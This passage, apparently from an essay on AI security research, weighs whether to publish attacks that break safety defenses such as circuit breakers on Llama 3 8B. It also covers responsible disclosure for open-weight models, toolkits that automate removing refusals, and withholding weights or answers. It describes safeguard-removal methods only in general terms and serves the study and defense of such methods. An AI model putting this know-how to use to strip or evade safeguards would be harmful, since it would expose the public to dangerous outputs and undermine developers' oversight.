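Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their attacks, but argue that keeping the results secret would be more dangerous because developers would go on using defenses that only appear to work, and attackers might discover the weaknesses anyway. For a closed service, researchers can adopt the usual compromise in computer security, which is to tell the company about a flaw and give it time to fix it before publishing the details.

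That compromise is much less useful for an open-weight model, since the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. A published attack may also help attackers target other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

Publishing the attacks from the re-tests probably created little immediate danger. An attacker who wants harmful answers from Llama 3 8B can download the ordinary version and remove its refusals, so breaking the version with circuit breakers gains them little. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open-weight language models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already available. Publication was valuable because it warned developers before they relied on these defenses to release a more dangerous model.

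Publishing an attack is riskier if a developer has released a highly capable model whose safety depends on a latent-space defense. There may be no unprotected version to download, so a working attack could give people abilities they could not easily get elsewhere. Publication would still warn other developers, but it would come too late to protect that model. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders attack a safeguard while the developer can still change or cancel the release.

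A separate concern is that software that automates attacks reduces the skill needed to remove safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* and *TamperBench* both automate the search for effective settings, which previously took some expertise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards. But developers need the same tools to run a serious test, and simpler methods for removing refusals were already public.

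Researchers can publish enough to correct a false claim without publishing everything they made. Wallace and colleagues described their method only in general terms and kept the retrained weights private. Dombrowski and colleagues released over a thousand questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks but withheld the answers. These restrictions make it harder for others to check the work, especially when a developer is testing its own model.

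Another compromise is to use a secret attack from a trusted outside tester, as Che and colleagues did with one from the UK AI Security Institute. Defenders can't train against an attack they haven't seen, so it remains useful for testing later models. But other researchers have to trust the institute's judgment that the attack was strong enough.
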